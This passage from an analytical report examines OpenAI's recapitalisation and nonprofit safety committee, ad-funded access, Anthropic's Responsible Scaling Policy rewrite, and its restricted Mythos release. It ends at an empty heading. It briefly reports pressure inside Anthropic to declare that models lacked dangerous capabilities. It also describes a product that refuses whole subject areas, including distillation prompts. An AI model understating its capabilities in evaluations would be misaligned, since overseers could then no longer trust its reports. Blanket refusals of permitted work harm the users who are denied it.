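This rough example leaves out the nonprofit's small direct stake in the old company, reportedly about 2%, and any later dilution of the 26%. New investors' caps, or the reported plan to raise existing caps each year, would have pushed the break-even point higher. A $500 billion valuation also doesn't mean OpenAI will pay out that sum. Investors accept such a price because they see some chance of a far larger payout, and the nonprofit gave up the most in the cases where that happens.

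Microsoft had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI, and its shares were now worth about $135 billion, or about ten times as much, with no cap on further gains. On paper, it had already passed the $92 billion return it had been aiming for in 2023.

The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to more shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. This could restore some of what the nonprofit lost at the top of the table, but OpenAI has not published how many shares the warrant covers. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant rewards the Foundation for favouring speed over caution. That concern may be overstated because, as OpenAI describes it, the payout depends on the share price at the end of the 15 years, so a hasty release that led to disaster in year five could make the warrant worthless.

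The nonprofit's ordinary equity stake probably matters more. Under the caps, most of the nonprofit's return would have come only after investors had received their maximum returns. Now it gains 26 cents from every dollar added to the company's value, including value added by releasing a routine product a month earlier.

To secure Microsoft's consent, OpenAI also contracted to buy another $250 billion of its Azure services, although Microsoft gave up its exclusive position as OpenAI's cloud supplier, Fortune (2025) reported. Microsoft kept rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, including any built after OpenAI reaches AGI. Its earlier rights had excluded AGI. Not For Private Gain notes that this exclusion had left OpenAI free not to commercialise AGI if that was best for humanity.

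According to TechInformed, SoftBank paid its final $22.5 billion on 26 December 2025, two months after the recapitalisation, and the payment brought its holding to about 11%. It paid even though the nonprofit Foundation could still appoint every director. Investors evidently cared more about removing the profit cap than about formal control, or expected the Foundation to use its control sparingly.

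### What the attorneys general required

Bonta and Jennings agreed not to object to the recapitalisation in return for 20 commitments. Three bear directly on releases: the Foundation's power over directors, a rule about what directors may consider, and the power of a safety committee.

Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the Foundation alone can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. These rights come with special Class N shares, and only the Foundation's board can decide to give them up. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell most of its business or create other shares that vote on directors. Before the Foundation consents to a change of control, a new mission or weaker Class N rights, it must give the Attorney General's office 21 days' notice. This gives the Attorney General time to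 go to court, but not a veto.

Not For Private Gain found in the company's certificate of incorporation that directors can be removed by a two-thirds vote of shareholders as well as by the Foundation, though shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months. At the October 2025 holdings, and assuming one vote per share, the Foundation's 26% would not have been enough to block such a vote. Without the Foundation, reaching two-thirds would have required Microsoft and the holders of about 40 of the other 47 percentage points. Shareholders could therefore punish a director for being too cautious, but the Foundation would still choose the replacement.

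Ordinary public benefit corporation (PBC) law has directors balance stockholders' interests against the public's. On safety and security issues, OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission and must ignore stockholders' "pecuniary interests" along with everyone else's. Suppose a model would earn $1 billion in its first three months, but its testers want three more months. Under the ordinary rule, Anthropic's directors may treat the lost income as a reason not to delay, while OpenAI's may not count it as a loss to stockholders.

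How much this restrains them depends on what counts as a safety and security issue, and OpenAI has not published its interpretation. Prices, advertising and the size of the free service would presumably not count in most cases, so directors could balance those in the usual way.

The mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity can also favour release. Altman had told employees that serving so many people was one of the most direct ways to fulfil it. A director could argue that the $1 billion would serve the mission by buying computing for millions of additional users. The rule excluding stockholders' interests does not clearly prohibit that argument.

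The Safety and Security Committee, which must remain a committee of the nonprofit, has the most direct power. It can require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even where the risk thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework would permit release. Anthropic's trustees have no comparable power and would have to work through the directors they elect. OpenAI also promised a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can narrow a release, but nothing in the conditions lets it order a wider one.

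These conditions gave the public a representative who can take OpenAI to court, which PBC law alone does not provide. OpenAI must also make its senior managers available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year.

### The committee's members and decisions

Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. He sits on the Foundation's board and attends the company's board meetings as an observer. OpenAI names him as chair in its account of the structure but doesn't list the other members there.

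Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's board on 9 September 2026. He worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, according to TuttoTech's *Paul Christiano entra nel consiglio OpenAI* (2026), and was later one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that AI companies, including OpenAI, were not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He also wrote that the world should judge these companies by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

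Outsiders can verify very little about the committee. Most of what they know comes from Kolter's testimony at the trial of Musk's lawsuit in May 2026, which Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes. He said the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models", that its requests for more information had delayed others, and that nobody had pushed back. The published extracts don't identify the models or say how long the delays lasted, so they might have cost OpenAI a great deal of revenue or almost none. OpenAI has not published the approval contract or the 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority.

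The committee consists of part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the company. Taylor testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization", even though the nonprofit can halt a release.

After Christiano joined the Foundation's board, nine of its eleven directors also sat on the company's board. The attorneys general had required that by late October 2026 a second director, in addition to Kolter, serve only on the Foundation's board. Christiano appears to satisfy Delaware's version of this condition but might not satisfy California's, which refers to a "current" director and could mean someone who was already on the board in 2025.

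### Too little independence or too much

Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the company (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025)). According to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), OpenAI did not respond when CalMatters, a Californian news organisation, asked what would protect the Foundation's independence.

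Weissman's claim was too strong even at the time, since the nonprofit's board had dismissed Altman in 2023, and Kolter's testimony later weakened it further. But the overlap between the boards is a serious problem. The Foundation's main power is to replace the company's directors, most of whom also sit on its own board. To use that power, they would have to conclude, as guardians of the mission, that they had failed as directors of the business. OpenAI argues that shared directors avoid "fragmented governance" and that the structure still has the "strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry".

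Fried and Reiter raise the opposite objection in their 2026 paper, *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*. They fear guardians whom investors cannot restrain, as Unilever could not easily restrain the independent directors of its Ben & Jerry's brand. Fried told Gioino that the Foundation's directors are hardly more constrained than OpenAI's were in 2023. In his view, the 2023 directors put investors at risk and also defeated their own purpose, because Altman stayed while they and many safety researchers left. He doesn't expect the present board, which he says Altman chose, to do "anything crazy", but he worries about its successors over several decades.

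OpenAI's arrangement may be safer for investors than Ben & Jerry's. Shareholders can remove up to a third of the directors each year. The Foundation also owns a quarter of the company, so a decision that cut the company's value by 10% would have cost the Foundation about $13 billion at the October 2025 valuation. And the attorneys general can act if the Foundation's directors neglect the mission. A determined board could still refuse a very profitable release, but it needs that power to be useful as a safeguard.

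Fried and Not For Private Gain both predict that a stock-market listing will create pressure to change the arrangement. Fried said that if the structure makes it hard to sell shares at a good price, he would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to confirm that the Class N rights and the committee's contract will remain in force after a listing.

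### Musk's lawsuit and xAI's quiet change

On 18 May 2026 a federal jury ruled against Musk in his lawsuit over OpenAI's restructuring, Gioino reported, and the 2025 structure stayed in place. The verdict did not settle whether the Foundation received enough for giving up profits above the cap, or whether OpenAI was keeping its promises to the attorneys general. California's memorandum does not affect the parties' rights in other litigation. The trial helped explain the structure mainly through sworn testimony about how the nonprofit used its powers, including the two delays.

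CNBC reported in August 2025, citing state records, that Musk's AI company, xAI, had given up its formal commitment to the public. It had started in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation and had dropped that status by May 2024 without announcing it. Altman still listed xAI among the AI companies organised as PBCs when he defended OpenAI's plans in May 2025, and *OpenAI Reorganizes For Profit* still described it as one after OpenAI's recapitalisation that October.

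The status had probably made little visible difference to how xAI released its models, since rivals and reporters overlooked the change for so long. xAI also had no charitable parent that had to consent to the change. OpenAI Group, by contrast, would need the Foundation's approval to change its mission, and the Foundation would have to notify California three weeks before approving the change.

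## 2025–2026: Who pays for compute, and how many people get access

OpenAI dropped its profit cap partly so it could raise money to serve more people. But investors' money can cover computing costs only temporarily, and most people who use ChatGPT pay nothing. Anthropic has similar costs but covers them mainly by charging businesses, so the two companies have reasons to reach different people.

### One ChatGPT user in twelve pays

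According to Altman, ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in October 2025. In February 2026 it had over 900 million, of whom 50 million paid, according to CIOL's *ChatGPT Passes 900 Million Weekly Users as Paid Base Grows* (2026). By December 2026 it had more than 1.2 billion weekly users and over 100 million paying subscribers, according to Sostav's *Число пользователей с платной подпиской на ChatGPT превысило 100 млн* (2026), which cites Bloomberg.

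The share of users who pay appears to have risen from about 5.6% in February to 8.3% in December, but some of that increase may come from a change in counting. The December figure includes business subscriptions, while the February figure excludes more than 9 million paying business accounts that OpenAI listed separately. Including them raises the February share to 6.6%.

OpenAI also introduced a cheaper subscription, ChatGPT Go, which it first tried in India in August 2025 at ₹399 a month, or less than $5 (Willison, 2026, *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT*). By January 2026, OpenAI was selling Go in 171 countries and had brought it to the United States at $8 a month, compared with $20 for Plus. Subscribers get more messages, images and file uploads than free users.

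Consumers supplied about 60% of OpenAI's revenue in early 2026 and companies 40%, according to The Daily Upside's *OpenAI Touts Early Advertising Win After Buzzkill Cutbacks*. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* (2026) reported that Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, expected companies' share to reach half by the end of the year. OpenAI was therefore moving toward business customers like Anthropic's while looking for ways to earn money from everyone else.

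### What advertising changes

Altman had considered advertising a last resort, according to Planet Earth and Beyond's *OpenAI's Ads Are Worse Than You Thought* (2026). On 9 February 2026, OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT with logged-in adults in the United States on the free and Go plans. Plus and the more expensive plans have no ads, though OpenAI has not ruled out adding them to other paid plans, according to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*. By the end of August, ads had reached more than 40 countries.

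OpenAI matches ads in ChatGPT to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the ads the user has responded to. The ads are labeled and appear separately from the answer. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promised that ads would not influence answers and that advertisers would not see conversations. It also ruled out ads for users it believes are under 18 and in conversations about health, politics and other sensitive subjects.

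Run rates show how quickly OpenAI's business grew. A run rate is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, so these figures are higher than what OpenAI had earned.

| 2026 | Advertising run rate | Weekly users | Run rate per weekly user |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | $100 million | about 900 million | 11 cents a year |
| End of August | $1 billion | just over 1 billion | about $1 a year |
| After Cyber Monday, 30 November | $3 billion | about 1.2 billion | about $2.50 a year |

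The last figure may be a holiday peak, since Friar said the run rate had been $2 billion before the holiday season, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Ads Business Alone Hits $1B Annualized Revenue* calculated that the August figure was only about 2.5% of OpenAI's total run rate. Some advertising agencies were complaining that month that the ads did not perform well, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026), so some of that revenue may not recur.

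Still, advertising can make additional free users profitable. If each one costs 50 cents a month to serve, an invented figure, 100 million more would cost OpenAI $50 million a month without ads. At the December rate of about 21 cents in ad revenue per user per month, the net cost would fall to about $29 million. If ads brought in 60 cents per user, OpenAI would instead earn $10 million a month. Once ad revenue exceeds the serving cost, a company that cares only about profit wants as many free users as it can find.

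OpenAI has not published what a free user costs, so it is unclear how close the company is to that point. On these averages, a Go subscriber in the United States pays as much in a year as advertisers pay for about 38 users. The advertising average includes people who never see an ad, so users who do see ads bring in more than the average.

Advertising rewards developers more for reaching some users than others. Asianet Newsable cites an estimate by the web analytics firm Similarweb that about 26% of ChatGPT's responses carry an ad, mostly when the user seems ready to buy something. An adult planning a kitchen renovation in Ohio is worth a lot to advertisers, while a 15-year-old doing homework or an adult who asks only about an illness brings in no ad revenue.

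### Anthropic's business customers

Anthropic earned about $3.8 billion in 2025 from usage-based charges for Claude and $789 million from subscriptions, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). Usage charges supplied about 83% of its revenue, and Anthropic has no need to discourage use that is billed this way as long as it has enough computing capacity.

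The number of Anthropic customers who had spent at least $100,000 over the previous 12 months rose from more than 950 in September 2025 to more than 11,900 a year later, according to Kahawatungu (2026). Anthropic also reported net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that a group of existing customers was spending about nine times as much as the same group had a year earlier.

Anthropic also depended on a few large customers, two of which each accounted for 12% of its 2025 revenue. Investors guessed that these were the coding tools Cursor and GitHub Copilot, according to *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026). The New Republic (2026) wrote that the largest buyers are widely believed to be SpaceX and Microsoft, which own those two products. Both products also offer rival models, and many of Anthropic's other large customers have no long-term contract, so they can leave if a competitor gets ahead.

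Anthropic's revenue became less concentrated in 2026. Its five largest customers together accounted for about 25% of revenue in the first nine months, and none accounted for more than 10%, according to ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026). But Anthropic still has a strong reason to get each new model to these customers quickly. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, pointed out that the company must pay for its computing even if they leave.

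If the guesses about Cursor and Copilot are right, a large buyer can also widen access to Claude. GitHub offered Claude 3.5 Sonnet to all Copilot users, who could use it without an Anthropic account. Counting visitors to Claude's website therefore understates how many people Anthropic reaches.

Anthropic also depends on other companies' sales networks. In 2025, 47% of its sales came through Amazon's and Google's clouds, and the two companies kept about 16 cents of each dollar, by Reuters' calculation. In the first half of 2026, the share through Amazon, Google and Microsoft was 48%, up from 11% in 2023, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026). Any company with an account at one of these clouds can add Claude to its existing bill. Anthropic warned investors that its partners might favour their own models, which would reduce access to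 Claude through their clouds without any decision by Anthropic.

Individuals matter to Anthropic's business mainly because they can lead to sales to their employers. In its registration statement, Anthropic calls them a "powerful top-of-funnel engine" and says they become advocates for Claude at work. If one free user in 10,000 eventually persuades an employer to sign a $100,000 contract, each free user is worth an average of $10 before costs, four times what ChatGPT's ads earned per user at their December rate. The conversion rate is invented, but the example shows how a company without ads can afford a free service. Its best prospects are programmers and office workers, and it has little commercial reason to seek out pensioners or subsistence farmers.

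### The refusal of advertising

In February 2026 Anthropic promised to keep Claude free of ads and made the promise a theme of its first Super Bowl campaign. Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* argues that people tell an AI assistant things they would tell a trusted adviser, and that an ad-funded assistant has a reason to look for something to sell when someone mentions trouble sleeping. It adds that even ads kept apart from the answers would encourage a company to maximise the time people spend with the product.

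OpenAI had already promised not to optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. But Zoë Hitzig, a researcher there, resigned over the ads that month, warning that OpenAI risked copying social media companies' pursuit of engagement. Anthropic similarly argued that advertising incentives tend to expand once a company builds them into its revenue targets. OpenAI's ads are too new to show whether these warnings are right, but a business that grew from $100 million to $3 billion a year in nine months will be hard to keep from influencing product decisions.

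Altman responded to the campaign by saying that Anthropic sold an expensive product to rich people, while OpenAI needed to reach the billions who could not pay for subscriptions. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) had argued that ads would let more people use the company's tools with fewer limits or without paying.

Altman's reply has some merit. Anthropic has a free service, and it pointed to discounts for nonprofits and training for educators in more than 60 countries. But when it said it might consider cheaper plans and regional prices, OpenAI was already selling Go across most of the world.

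Refusing ads cost Anthropic very little. The Emarketer analyst Nate Elliott said in June that Claude was "just not competitive as a consumer AI platform", according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*. If Claude had a tenth of ChatGPT's audience and earned as much per user from ads as ChatGPT did in August, ads would bring in about $100 million a year. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter alone was $11.6 billion. An ordinary company with the same customers might well have refused ads too, and would have received the same publicity. Anthropic also didn't rule out ads in the future, promising only to be transparent about its reasons if it changed its mind.

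### Limits, price tiers and smaller models

When a developer has too little computing power for everyone who wants its models, it has to ration access. Both companies do this in three ways. They raise prices, which favours people with money. They limit how much each person uses, which mainly affects heavy users. They also give some people a smaller model that costs less to run.

From 9 February 2026, free users in OpenAI's ad test could turn ads off if they accepted fewer messages a day. A user who opts out costs no more per message than one who doesn't, but brings in less money. On 10 August, OpenAI removed the limit on text conversations for free users, according to the Chinese technology column *ChatGPT付费用户5000万多吗* (数码速览, 2026). If the report is right, OpenAI widened access just as additional conversations were starting to give it more places to show ads.

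On 28 August 2025, Anthropic added weekly usage limits to its Pro and Max subscriptions, for which customers paid a fixed fee regardless of use. It said that the limits would affect fewer than 5% of subscribers, and that some people had been running its coding tool day and night.

Anthropic and OpenAI keep their strongest models for people who pay. When Anthropic launched Claude 4 in May 2025, free users got the mid-sized Sonnet 4 and only paying customers got the larger Opus 4. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 that August, free users got it too, but ChatGPT switched them to a smaller version once they reached a limit. Only the more expensive plans included GPT-5 Pro. In December 2026, OpenAI extended Dots, an agent that carries out tasks on a computer, to Plus subscribers.

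A company can also save computing power by closing a product. In March 2026 OpenAI shut down its video app Sora while it concentrated on business customers and programmers. Sora cost an estimated $15 million a day to run, or about $5.5 billion a year. Its users were among the people OpenAI says it exists to serve, but they brought in little revenue.

### Models that anyone can download

OpenAI made its widest release of the period on 5 August 2025, when it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b under a licence that allows commercial use. Gpt-oss-120b fits on one data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, whereas GPT-3 would have needed at least nine of the chips of its day. Gpt-oss-20b runs on a good laptop with 16 gigabytes. Users of gpt-oss need no account, pay OpenAI nothing and can keep using the models if OpenAI changes its policies or leaves their country.

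OpenAI postponed the release that summer for more safety tests because it could not recall the weights once they were public. Its staff retrained the larger model to be as harmful as they could in biology and hacking, and concluded that even this version did not reach the "high" level in the company's Preparedness Framework. This kind of test suits open weights because anyone who downloads the model can try the same retraining.

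OpenAI earns nothing directly when people run these models themselves or when another company hosts them. Amazon's cloud offered both models from the day of release. The release is therefore better evidence of a commitment to access than ads or subscriptions are, but it also had a commercial explanation. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable open model, R1, and Altman said soon afterwards that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about openness. Silicon UK's *Anthropic 'Reaches $3bn' AI Revenue Rate, Spurred By Business* described fears that such competitors would turn AI models into a commodity. OpenAI could keep developers familiar with its technology by giving away two models weaker than the ones it sold.

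Anthropic has not published the weights of any Claude model. Safety and revenue both favour keeping them private, as they did with GPT-3. Amazon and Google keep about 16 cents of each dollar they collect for Claude, and with open weights they could keep all of it. Keeping the weights private fits Anthropic's public benefit purpose, but it would be just as sensible for a company without one.

### Access as the mission

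OpenAI lists "mission alignment" as the first of its advertising principles and says that its pursuit of advertising always supports making AI more accessible. Altman had argued for removing the profit cap on the grounds that wide access serves the mission but is expensive. The case for advertising is a coherent extension of that argument, since advertisers can now supply some of the money.

It is harder to argue that the mission *requires* wide access, because people can benefit from AI without using it, as the earlier example of drug discovery shows. Using AI can also do harm. Anthropic told investors that the effects of regular use on "mental health, cognitive development, and social behavior" were not yet fully understood. According to Mint's *OpenAI’s ad business hits $1 billion within 200 days*, the European Union designated ChatGPT a very large online platform on 31 August 2026, so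 OpenAI has to assess and reduce risks to minors and to users' well-being. The same day, OpenAI announced that its advertising run rate had reached $1 billion, under the title *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026).

Google's Gemini assistant had 950 million monthly users in July 2026, while ChatGPT had nearly a billion weekly users. The two measures differ, and Gemini benefits from Google's search engine, but Google had brought AI to a comparable number of people as an ordinary company with no duty to humanity. Wide access alone is therefore weak evidence that a public-interest mandate caused a developer to release its models widely.

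OpenAI's motives are easier to judge from its choices when wider access and revenue conflicted, and those choices were mixed. It gave away gpt-oss, but it also closed Sora and gave fewer messages to people who declined ads. Most of its expansion looks like commercial growth that also fits its mission, so its stated motive may still be sincere. Anthropic similarly calls wider access "central to our public benefit mission" in public, while describing individuals to investors as a source of company sales.

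Free users in countries where advertisers pay little would be a better test of whether revenue determines access. They cost OpenAI about as much to serve as free users in America, and it may never recover that cost. OpenAI served them without ads for more than three years, though it could hope that some would subscribe later and could show investors a larger audience. If it keeps their message limits the same as Americans' now that it knows how much ad revenue each country's users bring in, revenue will be a poor explanation for how much access they get. OpenAI has not published costs, ad revenue or message limits by country.

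## February–July 2026: Anthropic's strongest models go to selected customers

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped the central promise of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which was to hold back a dangerous model until its safeguards were ready. Six weeks later it still withheld its most capable model from general sale.

### The pledge to pause

Anthropic's old policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and the company would pause development and deployment if it could not put the next level in place in time. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two lists instead. One covers what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do, such as maintaining its ASL-3 protections against people with basic technical training who want to make chemical or biological weapons. The other contains recommendations for the whole industry, including security strong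 enough to stop state-backed hackers from stealing a model's weights. Anthropic wrote that it could not commit to following these recommendations unilaterally.

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the change affects future models. Anthropic's default used to be demanding safeguards, which it could relax if competitors did not match them. The default is now modest safeguards, and Anthropic will adopt the stronger ones only if competitors do or if it has a clear lead.

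The condition about a lead applies only to a "highly capable" model, which for now means one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one year. Anthropic must also have clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It would then delay until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead.

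Suppose Anthropic finishes such a model in January and needs until June to make it safe. It has to wait until June if no rival is close, but if it learns in March that a rival will finish in April, its obligation ends in March. Anthropic also promised to delay if all its competitors at that level had strong safety measures and its own were weaker. A single competitor at that level without strong safety measures would free Anthropic from both obligations. Amodei's decision to hold back the first Claude in 2022 ended similarly, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

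Amodei and the board approved the new policy unanimously, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, which summarises a TIME report. By then the Long-Term Benefit Trust had the right to elect a majority of the directors, but Anthropic only has to consult the Trust before changing the policy.

The trustees did gain the power to approve or reject some of the Risk Reports that Anthropic now publishes every three to six months. Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, decide whether a report's assessment is adequate, and the board and the Trust hear about it afterwards. But if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that other companies' models create similar risks, both the board and the Trust must approve the report. This is closer to a vote on a release than anything the trustees had before, but it applies only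 if Anthropic acknowledges relying on that argument.

### Why Anthropic rewrote the policy

Anthropic's main reason was that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that Amodei and the head of Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation.

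Anthropic (2026) also admitted that its capability levels had been harder to apply than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But those tests did not establish that the risk was high, and laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials ended. Some safeguards for later levels also looked impossible for one company to implement alone, and Anthropic cited a RAND report that described the highest standard of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

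Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that a model would cross the next thresholds within two years, and declaring that one had would have forced the company to pause or slow down. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewrite, describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls, but his account is direct evidence that the old policy created the incentive its critics had feared.

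Without that penalty, Anthropic can describe a danger more honestly, but it can also release the dangerous model. Karnofsky accepts this tradeoff because he wants the most risk reduction "per unit of business pain". He expects very burdensome rules to provoke a backlash and lead staff to follow the letter of the rules while ignoring their purpose. He also doubts that such a policy would make any frontier company pause for long on its own.

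Critics mostly objected to the broken promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, as saying Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company "to a mast". One employee, Evan Hubinger, had publicly rebuked a sceptic for doubting that the conditions for a pause were clear. thezvi argues that Anthropic benefited from the impression that the policy was binding, because it helped people decide whether to work for the company or support it.

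Anthropic could reply that it had always reserved the right to revise the policy. The second version also let it lower its safeguards if another developer had already passed a threshold without equivalent protection, but the new policy allows Anthropic to cross the threshold first. Even so, thezvi and Habryka both thought the old policy unworkable and preferred that Anthropic retreat from it openly rather than quietly.

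Williams and Freund were negative at first but became more favourable, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause. They suggested less demanding promises that Anthropic could have kept on its own, such as employing a minimum number of safety staff or holding a board vote before deploying any model above a set capability level. Anthropic adopted neither in version 3.0, and by 8 July it had revised the policy four more times.

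### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing on 7 April. It attributed the model's skill at finding software flaws to its general ability to write and reason about code, and said it had not built the model only for hacking.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It gives three examples that the software's maintainers had already fixed:

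- A flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. An attacker could crash a machine just by connecting to it.
- A flaw in the video software FFmpeg was 16 years old. Automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching the problem.
- In Linux, the model combined several flaws on its own so that an ordinary user could take complete control of a machine.

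For many of the others, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint of a document. When Anthropic later releases the document, anyone can check it against the fingerprint to confirm that it wasn't written afterwards. At the time, however, outsiders had to take most of the findings on trust. The 73% success rate on expert-level hacking exercises came from an outside body, the UK's AI Security Institute, and Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* concluded that the danger was real but more limited than Anthropic had implied.

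Eleven partners joined Anthropic at the launch: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They could use the model to look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source software, and Anthropic asked them to share what they learned where they could.

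Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use, an average of just under $2 million per organisation. After that, participants would pay $25 per million tokens sent and $125 per million received, more than eight times the price of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. Anthropic also gave $4 million to organisations that support open-source security.

Anthropic did not plan to sell this version generally, but it wanted to sell models of the same class once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous output. It planned to test these safeguards first on a less capable model. Before June, it extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than fifteen countries.

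The Responsible Scaling Policy did not require any of this. Anthropic had removed references to cyber operations from version 3.0, and earlier versions had listed them only as something it was still assessing. Anthropic said it limited the release because of the model's large jump in capability. It also wrote that the decision did not stem from the policy, in a line that a commenter quotes under the LessWrong post *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier what do I think*. The commenter was answering the charge that the policy had failed to restrict a dangerous model, and thought Anthropic was responding to a specific threat. Both the charge and the commenter's view can be true, because managers made a cautious choice that their written rules did not require.

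### Caution, computing or publicity

The suspicion that Anthropic was simply short of computing power grew that spring. *Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* (Lee, 2026) reported that by May, Anthropic's services had become so unreliable that the industry was talking about it. OpenAI told investors that a shortage of computing power explained the delay, according to *Claude Mythos Delay Sparks Debate on Compute Limits and AI Safety Concerns* (Adepu). OpenAI was not a neutral source, but its claim is credible because Anthropic later admitted that demand consistently exceeded its supply.

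A shortage of chips explains why Anthropic would limit use, but it does not explain well how Anthropic chose the users. A company that wanted the most revenue from scarce chips would have sold to the highest bidders. Several launch partners were rich enough to be among them, and Anthropic had commercial reasons to please Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also resold Claude. But it also invited open-source maintainers, who could pay very little, and gave away the initial use. Most of the organisations were alike in that a flaw in their software would endanger many other people.

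The high cost of serving the model is a weaker explanation for limiting it to selected customers. Anthropic had already set a price of $125 per million tokens and could have offered the model to anyone willing to pay it. If that price did not cover the cost, Anthropic could have charged more.

The June release is a better test of whether Anthropic restricted hacking functions to save computing power. Anthropic sold one new model in two forms at the same price, and ordinary customers could buy only the form with safeguards. Giving them the other form would have used no more chips, so by June, at least, the restriction was not a way to save computing power.

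This doesn't settle the reason for the April decision, because Mythos 5 was a new model and cost 60% less than Mythos Preview. Anthropic may have had both better safeguards and cheaper computing by June. Most likely, safety concerns would have been enough to keep Mythos Preview off general sale in April, and a shortage of chips made the decision much easier.

The restriction brought publicity. Low (2026) quotes a commentator who thought Anthropic was right to take the model seriously but called it "clever marketing" to tell people that a product was too strong for them. Anthropic could have got publicity without recruiting dozens of organisations or helping them fix their software. The desire for publicity may still have affected how dramatically the company described the danger.

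### One model, two products

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5 for vetted partners. The two differ only in their safeguards. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Fable 5 does not respond to prompts about security, biology, chemistry or distillation.

Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Blocking it could serve safety, since a copy might have no safeguards, but it also protects Anthropic from imitation by rivals. A customer cannot tell from a refusal whether the safeguards are mainly meant to protect the public or the company's revenue.

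LLM Reference, a site that catalogues models, reports that Anthropic removed Mythos 5's cyber safeguards for every Glasswing participant but removed its biology safeguards only for approved biomedical organisations. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 each cost $10 per million tokens sent and $50 per million received.

The split changed the financial effect of safeguards. In an invented example, a model on general sale brings in $300 million a month and costs $100 million a month to serve. Without adequate safeguards, the developer can offer it only to vetted customers, who bring in $15 million a month and cost $5 million a month to serve.

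| Invented example, per month | Revenue | Serving cost | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted customers only | $15 million | $5 million | $10 million |
| General sale, safeguards add 25% to serving costs | $300 million | $125 million | $175 million |
| General sale, safeguards add 1% | $300 million | $101 million | $199 million |

Even the cheap safeguards cost money, but releasing the model with the expensive ones is still far more profitable than keeping it from the public. A developer that won't sell a dangerous model unprotected therefore has a strong commercial reason to invest in protection. It also has a reason to decide early that the protection works, because each month it delays release costs it at least $165 million in this example. Low noted that Anthropic was under pressure to justify its valuation before going public and that Fable 5 could become a valuable source of money.

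Access to the restricted functions widened gradually, which is roughly what one would expect from a company that was cautious about particular functions. By October, security professionals could apply for one of three access tiers covering Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic normally required these customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could look for misuse, which some organisations with confidential work would find hard to accept.

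### What the safeguards cost

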